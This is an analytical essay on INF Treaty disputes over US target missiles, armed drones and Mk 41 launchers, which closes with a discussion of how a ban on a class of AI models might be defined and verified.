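He also asked why, if Russia really objected to targets, its negotiators had agreed in New START to exempt five silos in California that he said the United States had converted to launch them. But New START exempted those silos because they had been converted for interceptors. Even silos converted for targets would have been a poor example, because paragraph 12 required launchers to be above ground. A target fired from a silo would have been allowed only if it flew more than 5,500 kilometers.

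Moore's argument about conversion was stronger. He expected Russia to argue that stages from a retired strategic missile could be reassembled with a nuclear warhead and flown to a shorter range. He answered that no American nuclear weapon still used these stages and that the United States had no program to put them back into service. He also noted that the Foreign Ministry had not explained which characteristics of the targets it considered too similar.

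The fullest public arguments came from people close to one government or the other, and neither Khromov nor Moore worked through all the conditions. Under these conditions, the United States has the stronger case on the intercept and radar tests. There is reasonable doubt about the demonstrations and Fort Wingate, but neither would amount to a violation unless a Hera also flew 500 kilometers outside the exception.

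The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reports that in June 2015 the Russian Foreign Ministry listed the targets among activities it said rested on a "very loose interpretation" of the treaty. The dispute was indeed about interpretation. To resolve it, the two governments would have had to agree on what "objects" meant and on how a new target could make its first flight. Better photographs of Hera would not have settled either question. In the spring of 1988 the governments had settled the meaning of "weapon" in about a month by exchanging notes, but they never did the same for target missiles.

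## Armed drones: whether they were cruise missiles under the treaty

Russia also complained about American armed drones, which it said were ground-launched cruise missiles. Article II(2) defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. This definition fit the Tomahawk in 1987, but by 2001 it also fit the Predator, a slow American drone that could fire two Hellfire anti-tank missiles and then return to land on a runway. The larger Reaper followed a few years later.

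| Part of the definition | MQ-1 Predator | MQ-9 Reaper |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned | Yes, a crew on the ground flies it | Yes, a crew on the ground flies it |
| Self-propelled | Piston engine and propeller | Turboprop engine |
| Flies by aerodynamic lift | Yes | Yes |
| Ground-launched | Takes off from a runway | Takes off from a runway |
| Tested or deployed to deliver a weapon | First fired a missile in flight in February 2001 | Carried weapons in combat from 2007 |
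| Range of 500 to 5,500 km | About 1,240 km | About 1,850 km |

The ranges in the table are the US Air Force's usual figures. The treaty would probably have given higher ones, because it measured a cruise missile's flight path until the fuel ran out, so hours spent circling over a target would have counted. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, describes the Pentagon's 1993 requirement for the drone. It had to fly 500 miles (805 kilometers) from its base and stay over the target for at least 24 hours. At the Predator's cruising speed of about 148 kilometers an hour, such a mission would cover:

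(2 × 805 km) + (24 hours × 148 km per hour) ≈ 5,160 km

That is just under the treaty's upper limit of 5,500 kilometers. A Predator that could circle for another two and a half hours would have exceeded the limit and fallen outside the ban. But the requirement was for an unarmed drone, and carrying two Hellfire missiles would have shortened the flight.

### American lawyers stop the Predator

American officials were the first to conclude that the treaty banned the armed Predator. In June 2000 General John Jumper, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, chose the Hellfire missile to arm the drone. He wanted a way to hit the kind of moving targets that pilots had struggled to find during the 1999 war over Kosovo. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) recounts that the project first needed approval from the Compliance Review Group, a Pentagon committee that checked new weapons against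 arms control treaties.

The State Department's general counsel then gave the opinion that an armed Predator would be a banned cruise missile. Emails that the National Security Archive published show that this alarmed the Air Force. One officer warned of a "serious setback" for the Predator and for later combat drones. Jumper told the Air Force chief of staff that the opinion should not be allowed "to stand or to ripen."

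The engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator while they waited for a decision. According to Whittle, they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses, mounted a Hellfire on one, and ran wires from its launcher to the computer in the fuselage. By October 17 they had done everything they could without a decision. In November, Lopez, a reporter for *Flight International*, wrote that the Air Force had suspended the flight tests planned for that month and that the Predator's range fell within the ranges the treaty banned.

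The lawyers had good reason to settle the question before the first test. If the Predator was a cruise missile, a single flight test with a Hellfire would have obliged the United States, under the type rule, to give up every Predator it had, including those that had only ever carried cameras. The Air Force had 16 Predators in 2000, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*.

On December 21, 2000, Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ruled in a memo that the armed Predator complied with the treaty. The memo also cleared the X-45A, an experimental drone that its designers had meant to carry weapons from the start. The written reasons were still classified when the National Security Archive published the memo in 2014, but the Archive's account credits Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official who had worked at the State Department when the treaty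 was negotiated. Clarke argued that a cruise missile by definition had a warhead and the Predator did not. He considered the Predator only a platform, because it had landing gear and was designed to return to base.

The Air Force fired an inert Hellfire missile from a flying Predator on February 16, 2001, and a live one five days later. On October 7, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator fired a missile in combat for the first time.

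### Russia's complaint and the American reply

Russia had raised the issue of armed drones in the treaty's Special Verification Commission by 2002, according to the State Department's December 2017 fact sheet. It complained publicly in 2014, after the United States accused it of testing a banned cruise missile. The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* quotes the Foreign Ministry as saying American armed drones "fall into the category of ground-based cruise missiles as defined by the Treaty." Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov repeated the charge in a December statement carried in Interfax's *Issue of U.S.' strike drones must be resolved within legal framework*.

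Neither statement gave the reasoning, which is short. A Reaper has no pilot on board, has an engine and flies on wings, so it is a cruise missile under Article II(2). It takes off from land and carries weapons, so it is a ground-launched cruise missile. Its range is between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, so the treaty bans it. Russia could prove this without intelligence, because the United States published the drone's range and announced many of its strikes.

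Thomas Moore, the former Senate staffer who had also defended the American target missiles, replied in Arms Control Wonk that Russia had not shown that any of these drones was a "weapon-delivery vehicle." This was a poor answer, because by 2014 Predators had been firing missiles in combat for almost thirteen years.

In a fact sheet reproduced by DefenseMirror, the State Department said that the United States took "missile" in the treaty to mean a one-way system, so the treaty did not restrict drones that return and can be reused. The department named five such drones that the United States had armed: the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper.

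The United States needed this argument even for its smaller drones. The Shadow's radio link normally keeps it within about 125 kilometers of its operators, but it can stay in the air for at least six hours at around 130 kilometers an hour. If it flew until its fuel ran out, it would cover about 780 kilometers, well over the treaty's minimum.

The department also pointed out that Russian companies had been developing armed drones for years. Under Russia's reading, the treaty would have banned many of those drones too, which made Russia's position awkward but did not answer the legal question.

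### Testing the reply on the wording

The main difficulty for the American reply is that the treaty defined a ballistic missile as "a missile that has a ballistic trajectory" but a cruise missile as a "vehicle". A Russian lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to limit a definition to missiles and did not do so in Article II(2).

The State Department's analysis of January 1988, which the White House sent to the Senate, describes the treaty as defining a cruise missile as "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle." The words "a missile that is" do not appear in the treaty's definition. If they did, the United States could have argued that a Reaper was not a missile in the first place. The analysis is some evidence of how American officials understood the definition before anyone argued about drones, but it did not bind Moscow, and it does not state that a missile has to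 be a one-way system.

Clarke's point about the warhead is weaker. Article II does not require a cruise missile to have one, and the definition of a weapon in the notes of May 1988 plainly includes a Hellfire under a drone's wing. A vehicle could also be a cruise missile without hitting the target itself. One version of the Tomahawk, for example, scattered small bombs over one target and could then fly on to another.

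The US position has more support in Article VII(4), which measures a cruise missile's range from the point of launch "to the point of impact." A drone that lands on a runway has no point of impact in the usual sense. But the same sentence defines range for a vehicle that flies until its fuel runs out, and a Reaper that did so would also hit the ground. The phrase shows what kind of vehicle the drafters had in mind but does not exclude other kinds.

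The definition of a launcher also suggests that armed drones were not cruise missiles under the treaty. Article II(4) describes a launcher of ground-launched cruise missiles as either fixed or a vehicle that carries, raises and fires the missile. The treaty required the parties to destroy these launchers along with the missiles. A Predator drone needs only a runway to take off, and it is hard to believe the negotiators meant to count runways as missile launchers.

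On the other hand, the May 1988 notes excluded vehicles that did not deliver weapons. If every drone that returned to base was already outside the treaty, reconnaissance drones would not have needed that exclusion. This supports Russia's case a little, though one-way decoys would still have needed it.

The American distinction fit ordinary usage. Gormley (2003), in *New developments in unmanned air vehicles and land-attack cruise missiles*, described drones as reusable and cruise missiles as "always armed" and not reusable. But he also wrote that the Predator showed how drones could become "reusable weapon-delivery vehicles", a phrase that combined the American description of the drone with the treaty's term for a weapon.

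The treaty's purpose also supports the US position. A Predator would need about thirteen and a half hours to fly 2,000 kilometers, compared with two and a half for the ground-launched Tomahawk that the treaty eliminated. Even a large fleet of Predators would not have made a surprise attack on Moscow more likely.

The treaty's definition of a cruise missile, read alone, favors Russia's view that armed drones were covered, though the rest of the treaty supports the American view that they were not. The American reading is probably closer to what the negotiators intended, but it depends on a distinction between one-way and two-way vehicles that the negotiators never wrote down and that State Department lawyers had not relied on in 2000.

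### What the negotiators knew about drones

Armed drones already existed in 1987. On December 14, 1971, the US Air Force fired a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee target drone. Air & Space Magazine calls this the first launch of an air-to-ground missile from a remotely piloted aircraft. The Navy had also operated the DASH, a drone helicopter that carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but it never used these weapons in combat.

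The negotiators would have learned little about the treaty from these precedents. Crews usually released armed Firebees from a larger aircraft, and the DASH flew from warships, so neither was ground-launched. By 1987 the Air Force had lost interest in armed drones. The Army's main drone project, the Aquila, was meant to spot targets for artillery. Congress canceled it in 1988, after the Army had spent fourteen years and $1.2 billion without getting it to fly properly.

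The definition worked well enough while drones were unarmed, because the weapon-delivery test excluded them. The drafters did not need to say how a missile differed from a pilotless aircraft, since in practice only the missile carried a weapon. Once the Air Force armed the Predator with Hellfires, the treaty had no other test that clearly separated drones from cruise missiles.

According to Air & Space Magazine, the treaty prompted Congress to give the Pentagon's joint drone office authority only over "nonlethal" drones. Whittle dates the office to 1988, the year the treaty took effect. Congress may simply have been cautious, but its decision makes it harder to argue that everyone at the time thought armed drones were outside the treaty.

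The broad definition also made the treaty harder to evade. If the treaty had listed features of 1987 cruise missiles, such as their speed or engine type, either government could have designed a new missile without those features. The negotiators avoided that risk by describing only how the vehicle flew, but their definition also covered aircraft that they had no evident wish to ban.

### Proposals for an agreed definition

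In *Saving the INF Treaty*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Mizin (2018) suggested that the two governments settle the matter with new definitions, as they had done under the ABM Treaty. He identified the Reaper and the jet-powered Avenger as the kind of drone Russia was complaining about. He proposed making attack drones a third category of weapon under the treaty, alongside ballistic and cruise missiles, with new verification measures to distinguish them from banned cruise missiles. A joint group of technical experts would work out the details.

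Mizin did not say what limits should apply to the new category. To restrict attack drones separately, the two sides would probably have had to amend the treaty, which would have required another vote in the US Senate. They could more easily have exchanged short notes, as they did in 1988 over the word "weapon", saying that "missile" did not include reusable aircraft.

Ryabkov also said that the issue should be resolved within the treaty's legal framework, but Interfax does not report any proposed wording. Neither government had much reason to hurry. The United States was already flying its drones and denied that they needed an exemption. By resolving the issue, Russia would have given up a complaint that was useful while Washington was accusing it over the 9M729.

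*The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that the treaty's rigidity may have contributed to its collapse and recommends more flexible ways to review future agreements and resolve disputes. The drone dispute only partly supports this argument. The treaty did not require the parties to review old definitions, but they could have clarified the definition of a cruise missile at any time and did not do so in about seventeen years of complaints.

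### Drones that do not come back

One-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode on it, are cruise missiles under both the American and Russian readings of the treaty. They fit the literal definition in Article II(2), and they are also the "one-way systems" that the State Department said the treaty covered.

The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has used against Ukraine since 2022 and now builds domestically as the Geran-2. It has a small piston engine, a propeller and an explosive warhead, and crews can launch it from a truck. Ukraine has built long-range attack drones too, including the Liutyi and the FP-1. In December 2025, the United States sent a squadron of LUCAS drones to the Middle East. These closely resemble the Shahed and cost about $35,000 each.

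The table shows how the treaty would have treated these weapons if it had remained in force. The ranges are approximate, and some come from manufacturers.

| Weapon | Owner | Published range | Banned if launched from land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | Russia | 1,000 to 2,500 km | Yes |
| Liutyi | Ukraine | 1,000 km or more | Yes |
| FP-1 | Ukraine | Up to 1,600 km | Yes |
| FP-5 Flamingo | Ukraine | Up to 3,000 km | Yes, and its maker calls it a cruise missile |
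| LUCAS | United States | About 800 km | Yes |
| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | About 1,850 km | Disputed |

Ukraine appears in the table because it was one of the successor states that took over Soviet obligations under the treaty. Iran was never a party, so it would have been free to build Shaheds. Russia could not have bought them, though, because the treaty banned possession as well as production.

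The US Navy also launched a LUCAS from a warship in the Persian Gulf in December 2025, which the treaty would have allowed. The LUCAS exceeds the treaty's 500-kilometer minimum range by less than a Geran does. If its maker cut the fuel by about 40 percent, the drone would fly roughly 480 kilometers, and the treaty would not ban launching it from land.

The idea of such a drone is about as old as the treaty. General Atomics displayed its first aircraft called Predator at an air show in 1988, and the National Security Archive has a photograph of it. It was a "kamikaze drone" that the company's owner, Neal Blue, hoped would help NATO deter a Soviet invasion. The company abandoned it, and the later Predator came from a different designer. If the original could have flown 500 kilometers, the United States could not have tested or deployed it on land as a weapon.

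One-way drones have therefore not made the definition obsolete, but they have made weapons of this kind far cheaper and more numerous. In 2003 Gormley put the price of a land-attack cruise missile at $200,000. By the Ukrainian air force's count, Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones, including decoys, in July 2025, more than twice the number of missiles the two superpowers destroyed under the treaty.

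Decoys would have been harder to classify. Russia sends cheap Gerbera drones alongside its Gerans to distract Ukrainian air defenses. The treaty allowed unarmed decoys, but some Gerberas have carried small explosive charges. If an armed Gerbera could fly 500 kilometers, the type rule would have banned the unarmed ones too, unless the armed version counted as a separate type.

Converted light aircraft would have been harder to classify under the American distinction. Gormley had warned that someone could turn a kit airplane into an armed drone for about $50,000. In April 2024 Ukraine used A-22s, light airplanes designed to carry a pilot, to attack a Russian drone factory at Yelabuga, more than 1,000 kilometers from the border. The planes had landing gear, one of the features Clarke cited in defense of the Predator, but they flew without pilots and exploded at the target.

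On the American reading, these airplanes were missiles because Ukraine did not intend them to return. An inspector who saw one parked on an airfield the day before it flew could not have known Ukraine's intention. The State Department's test depended partly on what the owner planned to do with the aircraft, which is harder to check than whether it has wings, an engine or a seat for a pilot.

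## Launchers: the Mk 41 and equipment that can fire several kinds of missile

Russia's third complaint was about a launcher, the Mk 41. American warships use it to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and several other weapons, and the United States had installed it on land in Romania as part of a missile defense site. In November 2018 TASS quoted Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saying these launchers had caused "perhaps, our greatest alarm." American officials replied that the site could fire only interceptors. The underlying question was whether the treaty made a launcher illegal because of what it could fire, or only because of what someone had loaded into it or fired from it.

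### How the Mk 41 works

The Mk 41 is a block of vertical cells sunk into a ship's deck, each holding a missile in a canister. The missile flies straight up and then turns toward its target, so the crew does not have to aim the launcher. The U.S. Navy's *MK 41* (2021) lists Tomahawks, antisubmarine rockets and two families of air defense missile among the weapons the launcher can fire. A destroyer can carry 96 missiles this way, in whatever mix its mission requires.

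The manufacturer's brochure, Lockheed Martin's *MK41 VLS Vertical Launching System Product Card*, describes eight-cell modules in two lengths, about 6.7 and 7.6 meters. Only the longer module can hold a Tomahawk or a missile defense interceptor. The United States therefore could not have reassured Russia by using cells too short for a Tomahawk at its land sites, because the interceptors would not have fit either.

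Theodore Postol, a physicist and longtime critic of American missile defenses, explains in *Russia may have violated the INF Treaty* (2019) that all the canisters have the same outside dimensions and plug into the launcher through the same 145-pin connector. The electronics in each canister signal to the launch computer which missile is inside. Postol compares this to plugging a flash drive into a laptop. An observer cannot tell from the outside whether a closed canister holds a Tomahawk or an interceptor.

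The land-based system, Aegis Ashore, combines the Mk 41 with the radar and computers of an American destroyer to fire the SM-3, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles in flight. The first SM-3 launch from land took place at a test site in Hawaii in May 2014, and the site at Deveselu in Romania became operational in 2016. The Romanian site has three modules, or 24 cells. The United States had planned to open a second site, at Redzikowo in Poland, in 2018, but it was still under construction when the treaty ended.

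### What the treaty said about launchers

The treaty banned certain missiles and their launchers, so an empty launcher could be a violation. Article II(3) and (4) covered fixed launchers and mobile land-based launchers "for launching" a ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile. In Arms Control Wonk, the former Senate staffer Thomas Moore called it "wholly unclear" whether an Mk 41 on land would be a fixed launcher. But in its 1988 analysis, which the White House sent to the Senate, the State Department explained "fixed" as simply "non-mobile", which reasonably fits the launchers at Deveselu.

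The exception for interceptors in Article VII(3) covered the SM-3, so a launcher that could fire only the SM-3 was legal. But the exception applied to missiles and did not mention launchers, so it left open how to treat a launcher that could fire both exempt and banned missiles.

The type rules in Article VII(7) and (8) covered launchers. Paragraph 7 applied once a party had tested one launcher of a type for launching a ground-launched missile, and paragraph 8 applied once one launcher of a type had "contained or launched" such a missile.

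Paragraph 8 was the stricter of the two because loading a missile was enough for it to apply. Suppose an American crew had lowered one Tomahawk into a cell at Deveselu and removed it an hour later without firing it. If the Tomahawk counted as ground-launched while in a cell on land, paragraph 8 would have made all 24 cells launchers of a banned missile, and the cells in Poland too, if they were the same type.

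The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* concludes that Russia's charge fails because a launcher violated paragraph 7 only if it had actually launched a banned missile from the ground. This reasoning overlooks the word "contained" in paragraph 8. The conclusion probably still holds, because there is no public evidence that anyone had loaded a Tomahawk into an Aegis Ashore cell.

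### Launches at sea and the meaning of "type"

The US Navy had been firing Tomahawks from the Mk 41 for years. For those launches to make the Romanian site illegal, the type rules had to cover launches at sea, and the ship launchers had to be the same type as the land launchers.

| Do Tomahawk launches at sea count? | Are the ship and land launchers one type? | Status of the Romanian site |
|---|---|---|
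| Yes | Yes | Banned from the day it opened |
| Yes | No | Legal |
| No | Yes | Legal until someone loads or fires a Tomahawk in any Mk 41 of that type on land |
| No | No | Legal until someone loads or fires a Tomahawk in an Aegis Ashore launcher |

The launches at sea almost certainly did not count under the treaty, because a Tomahawk fired from a destroyer is not ground-launched and Article II(4) covered only fixed and land-based launchers. Russia could have replied that a ship's cell had contained a banned type, because the naval Tomahawk was so similar to the BGM-109G. But then every Mk 41 on an American warship would also have been illegal, which neither government had intended.

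It is harder to say whether the ship and land launchers were one type, because the treaty did not define "type". If they were, the launchers in Romania could have become illegal because of something the United States did with an Mk 41 elsewhere, such as firing a single Tomahawk from one on land in California.

Russia had the same problem with its Iskander launchers. In The Moscow Times (2017), the American arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis called the 9M729 a "treaty compliance nightmare", because if Russia had fired it from an Iskander launcher, all Iskander launchers would seem to be in violation. The United States applied the launcher type rule to the missile in its 2016 compliance report, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mizin also thought the rule would require Russia to destroy all such launchers, and said the 9M729 had a new launch vehicle. Russia would have wanted a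 narrow meaning of "type" for this vehicle and a broad one for the Mk 41, while the United States would have wanted the reverse.

### Russia's case from the hardware

The Russian Foreign Ministry made the charge publicly in the summer of 2014, before the Romanian site opened. According to Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, Russia reasoned that the treaty allowed the Mk 41 on a ship, but that once the United States put it on land, it became a ground-based launcher for an intermediate-range cruise missile, which neither side could possess.

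This version of the argument does not depend on whether the launches at sea count. It reads "for launching" in Article II(4) as "able to launch", so that a launcher on land that could fire a Tomahawk was banned even if nobody had ever fired one from it. The reading has a sensible purpose, because without it a government could build hundreds of such launchers on land, keep the missiles on ships, and bring the two together in a crisis.

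But "for launching" more naturally describes what a launcher is meant to do. The drafters did not use "capable" in the definition of a launcher, though they used it elsewhere. Article IV, for example, limited launchers by the number of missiles they were "capable of carrying or containing." A ban on everything that could launch a banned missile would also have been hard to limit, since governments can adapt a lot of ordinary equipment to launch missiles.

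Postol made the fullest technical case for Russia's position. He argued that the components in Romania were the same as those on American warships, and he called the State Department's claim that they could not launch a Tomahawk "simply not true."

American documents partly support him. The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ashore* (2012), a fact sheet from the Pentagon agency that runs the program, said that the system would use "the same components" as new destroyers, including the launcher. A later version, *Aegis Ashore* (2016), said "similar combat system elements" instead. The change may not have been a legal correction, because the agency's website still had the old wording in October 2016. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Aegis Ashore*, from an American group that supports the program, also lists the Mk 41 among the parts that the land and sea versions share.

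Russia's wording was also inconsistent. In April 2017, according to APA, the Foreign Ministry said the Romanian site had launch systems "similar to" the Mk 41. The phrase may only reflect the translation, but it is closer to the American description than to Postol's.

Postol's laptop comparison also reveals a gap in his argument. He notes that a computer needs a small program called a driver before it can use a new device, and the State Department said that the Romanian site lacked software of this kind. Postol was arguing from the design of the naval system, so he couldn't tell what American technicians had installed at Deveselu. The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* includes the argument that the system could launch cruise missiles "with simple modifications". If it needed modifications, the State Department's statement could have been true, but it would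 not have reassured Russia much.

He also argued that the site's radar was too weak to help stop long-range Iranian missiles, and that this gave Russia reason to suspect another purpose. But the agency's fact sheets describe a defense against short- to intermediate-range missiles, so being unable to stop longer-range ones would not prove a hidden purpose.

### The American case from testing and equipment

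The United States did not respond publicly to the charge at first. In June 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, rejected it in a speech, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. He acknowledged that the site looked like the system on a cruiser but said it lacked essential parts.

The State Department gave a fuller answer in its December 2017 fact sheet, which DefenseMirror reproduces. It said that Aegis Ashore had never "contained, launched, or been tested for launching" a banned missile, wording that closely follows paragraphs 7 and 8. If launches at sea did not count, the statement answered the charge under the type rules.

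The department also said that the site lacked the software, fire control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. This is plausible, because a Tomahawk needs a target and a planned route before launch, and an interceptor crew has no use for the equipment that provides them. The argument works even under the broader Russian reading of Article II(4), since a launcher that cannot fire a Tomahawk is not a Tomahawk launcher on either reading. But it holds only while the equipment is missing. American technicians could have brought it in later, and the department did not estimate how long that would take.

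Finally, the department claimed that the land-based launcher was "not the same launcher" as the Mk 41 on ships, although it used some of the same structural components. Mizin reports that Washington pointed to "observable, functionally related differences." This is an arms control term for visible differences that affect what a weapon can do, such as a bomber's lack of the fittings needed to carry cruise missiles. Neither a different coat of paint, which doesn't affect function, nor a missing line of code, which can't be observed, would qualify. The fact sheet did not list any physical differences in the cells, which made this claim the least convincing part of the American case.

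The fact sheet added that the basing agreements with Romania and Poland recorded the sites' defensive purpose. Moore wrote in Arms Control Wonk that the launchers at these sites would hold only SM-3s, but he acknowledged that what the same launcher could fire at sea depended on the choice of canister and certain software changes. An agreement with Romania could not bind the United States in its dealings with Russia, though the Romanian government might have objected if the United States had brought in Tomahawks.

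The military stakes were lower than one might expect from the dispute. If each site had 24 cells, the two together would have held 48 Tomahawks, half as many missiles as one destroyer can carry. The destroyer was legal and could move, while the sites were fixed and Russia knew exactly where they were. Postol replied that the same computers could control more than a hundred missiles if the United States added cells. He also feared a strike with almost no warning. Redzikowo is about 1,300 kilometers from Moscow, so a Tomahawk flying at 800 kilometers an hour would take more than an hour and a half to get there. Any surprise would come from flying too low for radar to detect, which ship-launched Tomahawks can also do.

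In February 2019, after the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty, Russia demanded that it destroy the Aegis Ashore system. Radio Farda quotes the Romanian minister Teodor Melescanu as calling the demand "purely an excuse" for Russia's own missile programs.

### The test of August 18, 2019

Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 on San Nicolas Island, off California. An official statement, reproduced in DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019), said that the missile was configured for a conventional warhead, left a "ground mobile launcher" and hit its target after more than 500 kilometers. That distance exceeded the treaty's lower limit but was well short of the missile's range, which Dahlgren (2019), in *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*, puts at 1,250 to 2,500 kilometers, depending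 on the version.

The launcher looked unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists cites an analyst who said the Pentagon seemed to have bolted an Mk 41 to a semi-trailer. It adds that this was not difficult engineering, since both the missile and the launcher already existed. The test came soon after the treaty ended, but that does not prove the United States had been cheating. Defense officials had announced the test in March, and the treaty did not ban planning.

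A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the test had used an Mk 41 but said that the system was not the same as Aegis Ashore, which the spokesperson called "purely defensive" and "not capable of firing a Tomahawk missile" (Willett, *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*). The Federation of American Scientists thought Russia's legal charge was wrong but described the launcher on the trailer as the same type as the one in Romania. In The Moscow Times (2019), Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association called the launch the first test of a Tomahawk with a land-based Mk 41 and predicted that Russia would claim vindication.

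The test gave Russia some support by proving that an Mk 41 could fire a Tomahawk from land with the right added equipment. It also made converting a naval launcher to a land-based one look like a small step. It did not show that the launchers at Deveselu could do the same, because the Pentagon could fit the test trailer with whatever software and fire control it wanted. Nor could the test make the site illegal in retrospect, since the treaty's type rules had lapsed with the rest of the treaty.

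If the Pentagon had held the same test a month earlier, the flight itself would have violated Article VI, and paragraphs 7 and 8 would have applied to every launcher of the same type. The United States could no longer have defended the Romanian site by saying that no one had fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41. It would have had to argue that the launcher on the trailer was a different type from those in Romania.

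### What inspectors could have checked

Satellite photographs can show the modules at Deveselu and perhaps the delivery of a new canister, but not what a canister contains or what software the launch computer runs. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, long before the site opened, so, as the Federation of American Scientists put it, Russia had to rely on an American promise.

Visiting inspectors could have learned more. If allowed to look inside every canister, they could have established that none of the 24 cells held a Tomahawk that day. They could also have looked for Tomahawk control equipment in the command building. Software would have been the hardest to check, because the United States would not have wanted Russian specialists to study its missile defense code, and technicians could have installed a different version after the inspectors left.

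On October 26, 2020, Vladimir Putin proposed a broadly similar exchange of inspections, with "reciprocal verification measures" at Aegis Ashore sites in Europe and at Russian bases in the Kaliningrad region, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania (Putin, 2020, *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*). He also offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO countries took reciprocal steps, but maintained that the missile had complied with the treaty.

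Accounts differ on what the inspectors would check. Liang writes that Putin wanted to confirm that the launchers in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles. Putin's statement describes a less demanding goal, confirming the absence of certain missiles at the agreed sites. Inspectors could have confirmed absence in a day by checking the canisters. To establish that the launchers could not fire Tomahawks, they would have had to examine the electronics and software, and the next upgrade could have made their finding out of date.

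Verifying absence would have been a sensible start, but Russia's side of the bargain was weak. PISM's *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, points out that Russia promised to keep the 9M729 out of all of European Russia but offered inspections only in Kaliningrad. In exchange for access to that small part of the territory, NATO would have opened both of its Aegis Ashore sites. The institute puts the missile's range at 2,000 to 2,350 kilometers, enough to reach American bases in Germany from elsewhere in European Russia. Russia could also have moved the missiles back from beyond the Urals in a crisis, because their launchers are trucks, whereas the Aegis Ashore launchers are fixed.

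The Federation of American Scientists suggested in 2019 that transparency might never have satisfied Putin, because he seemed to object to American missile defenses in Europe regardless of what they could fire. The 2020 offer is some evidence against this, although Russia gave up little by making it. According to Liang, Washington later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures but broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

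### Typhon and the Mk 70

The US Army then fielded a land-based version of the Mk 41. Its Typhon system, also called the Mid-Range Capability, combines the launcher with the ground equipment needed to fire Tomahawks. The treaty would have banned Typhon with little dispute, because the Army bought it as a mobile launcher for firing these missiles from land.

The Army took a Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024, and troops equipped with the system took part in exercises in Australia in July 2025. The United States agreed in 2024 to station Typhons in Germany, but by July 2025 it was reviewing that plan. On July 14, the German defense minister, Boris Pistorius, said Germany was interested in buying its own launchers.

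When Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025, its statement mentioned both the Typhon and the Mk 70, a version of the Mk 41 built into a shipping container. The US Navy took a Mk 70 to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in September 2023, and in December 2024 it announced that many of its smaller warships would carry them. Liang writes that the Mk 70 can fire Tomahawks by design, but that the US military had not tested it with one as of September 2025.

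The table compares these launchers by what the hardware allows, what equipment they have and what Americans have done with them on land.

| Launcher | Can its cells hold a Tomahawk? | Does it have the equipment to fire one? | Has it fired one from land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 41 on a destroyer | Yes | Yes | No, only at sea |
| Aegis Ashore | Yes, by length | No, according to the United States | No known launch |
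| Mk 41 on the 2019 trailer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typhon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mk 70 container | Yes | By design | Not as of September 2025 |

The Mk 70 would have been harder for the United States to defend than Aegis Ashore. Under paragraphs 7 and 8 alone, a container on Bornholm could have stayed legal as long as nobody had loaded it with a Tomahawk or tested one from it on land. The Navy could also have moved the same container between ships and islands from month to month. But American officials could not have claimed that it lacked the equipment to fire a Tomahawk or was built only for interceptors. Lockheed Martin advertises it for "mid-range precision fires", which would have given Russia a much better argument that the container was a launcher "for launching" a banned missile.

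## What a ban on a class of AI systems would measure

The disputes over target missiles, drones and launchers all concerned equipment that could do both a banned job and a permitted one. AI models are harder to define for a ban, because the same model can help a chemist and an army on the same day. A government that wanted to ban a class of them would need to define it by a property that other governments could check, as the INF negotiators did with range. Proposals so far use the amount of computation that went into training a model, what the model can do, or what its owner intends to do with it.

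### Authors who cite the treaty

*The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper by Alan Hickey of OpenAI, uses the INF Treaty as its case study. The paper is about foundation models, large models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey worries that a government will misjudge whether a rival's models are civilian or military, and that the mistake could cause a crisis. He calls the ease of telling the two apart "distinguishability", a term from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe.

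Hickey argues that the treaty was possible because both governments thought intermediate-range missiles were destabilizing and each was confident that it could identify the other's. (He describes the ban as covering cruise missiles, which leaves out the SS-20 and the Pershing II.) He finds no similarly clear dividing line for AI models, whether in their inputs, capabilities, uses, or deployment. A government can run military simulations on computers it bought for climate modeling, and a model trained to help doctors could also sort the wounded on a battlefield. Because developers keep making models more general, he concludes that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on the models.

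The treaty's history supports him up to a point. Its negotiators also limited the platform, by banning the missile and letting each side keep the warhead. But an inspector could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one, so they banned both. Much of the treaty's clarity came from rules like this, which made difficult distinctions unnecessary.

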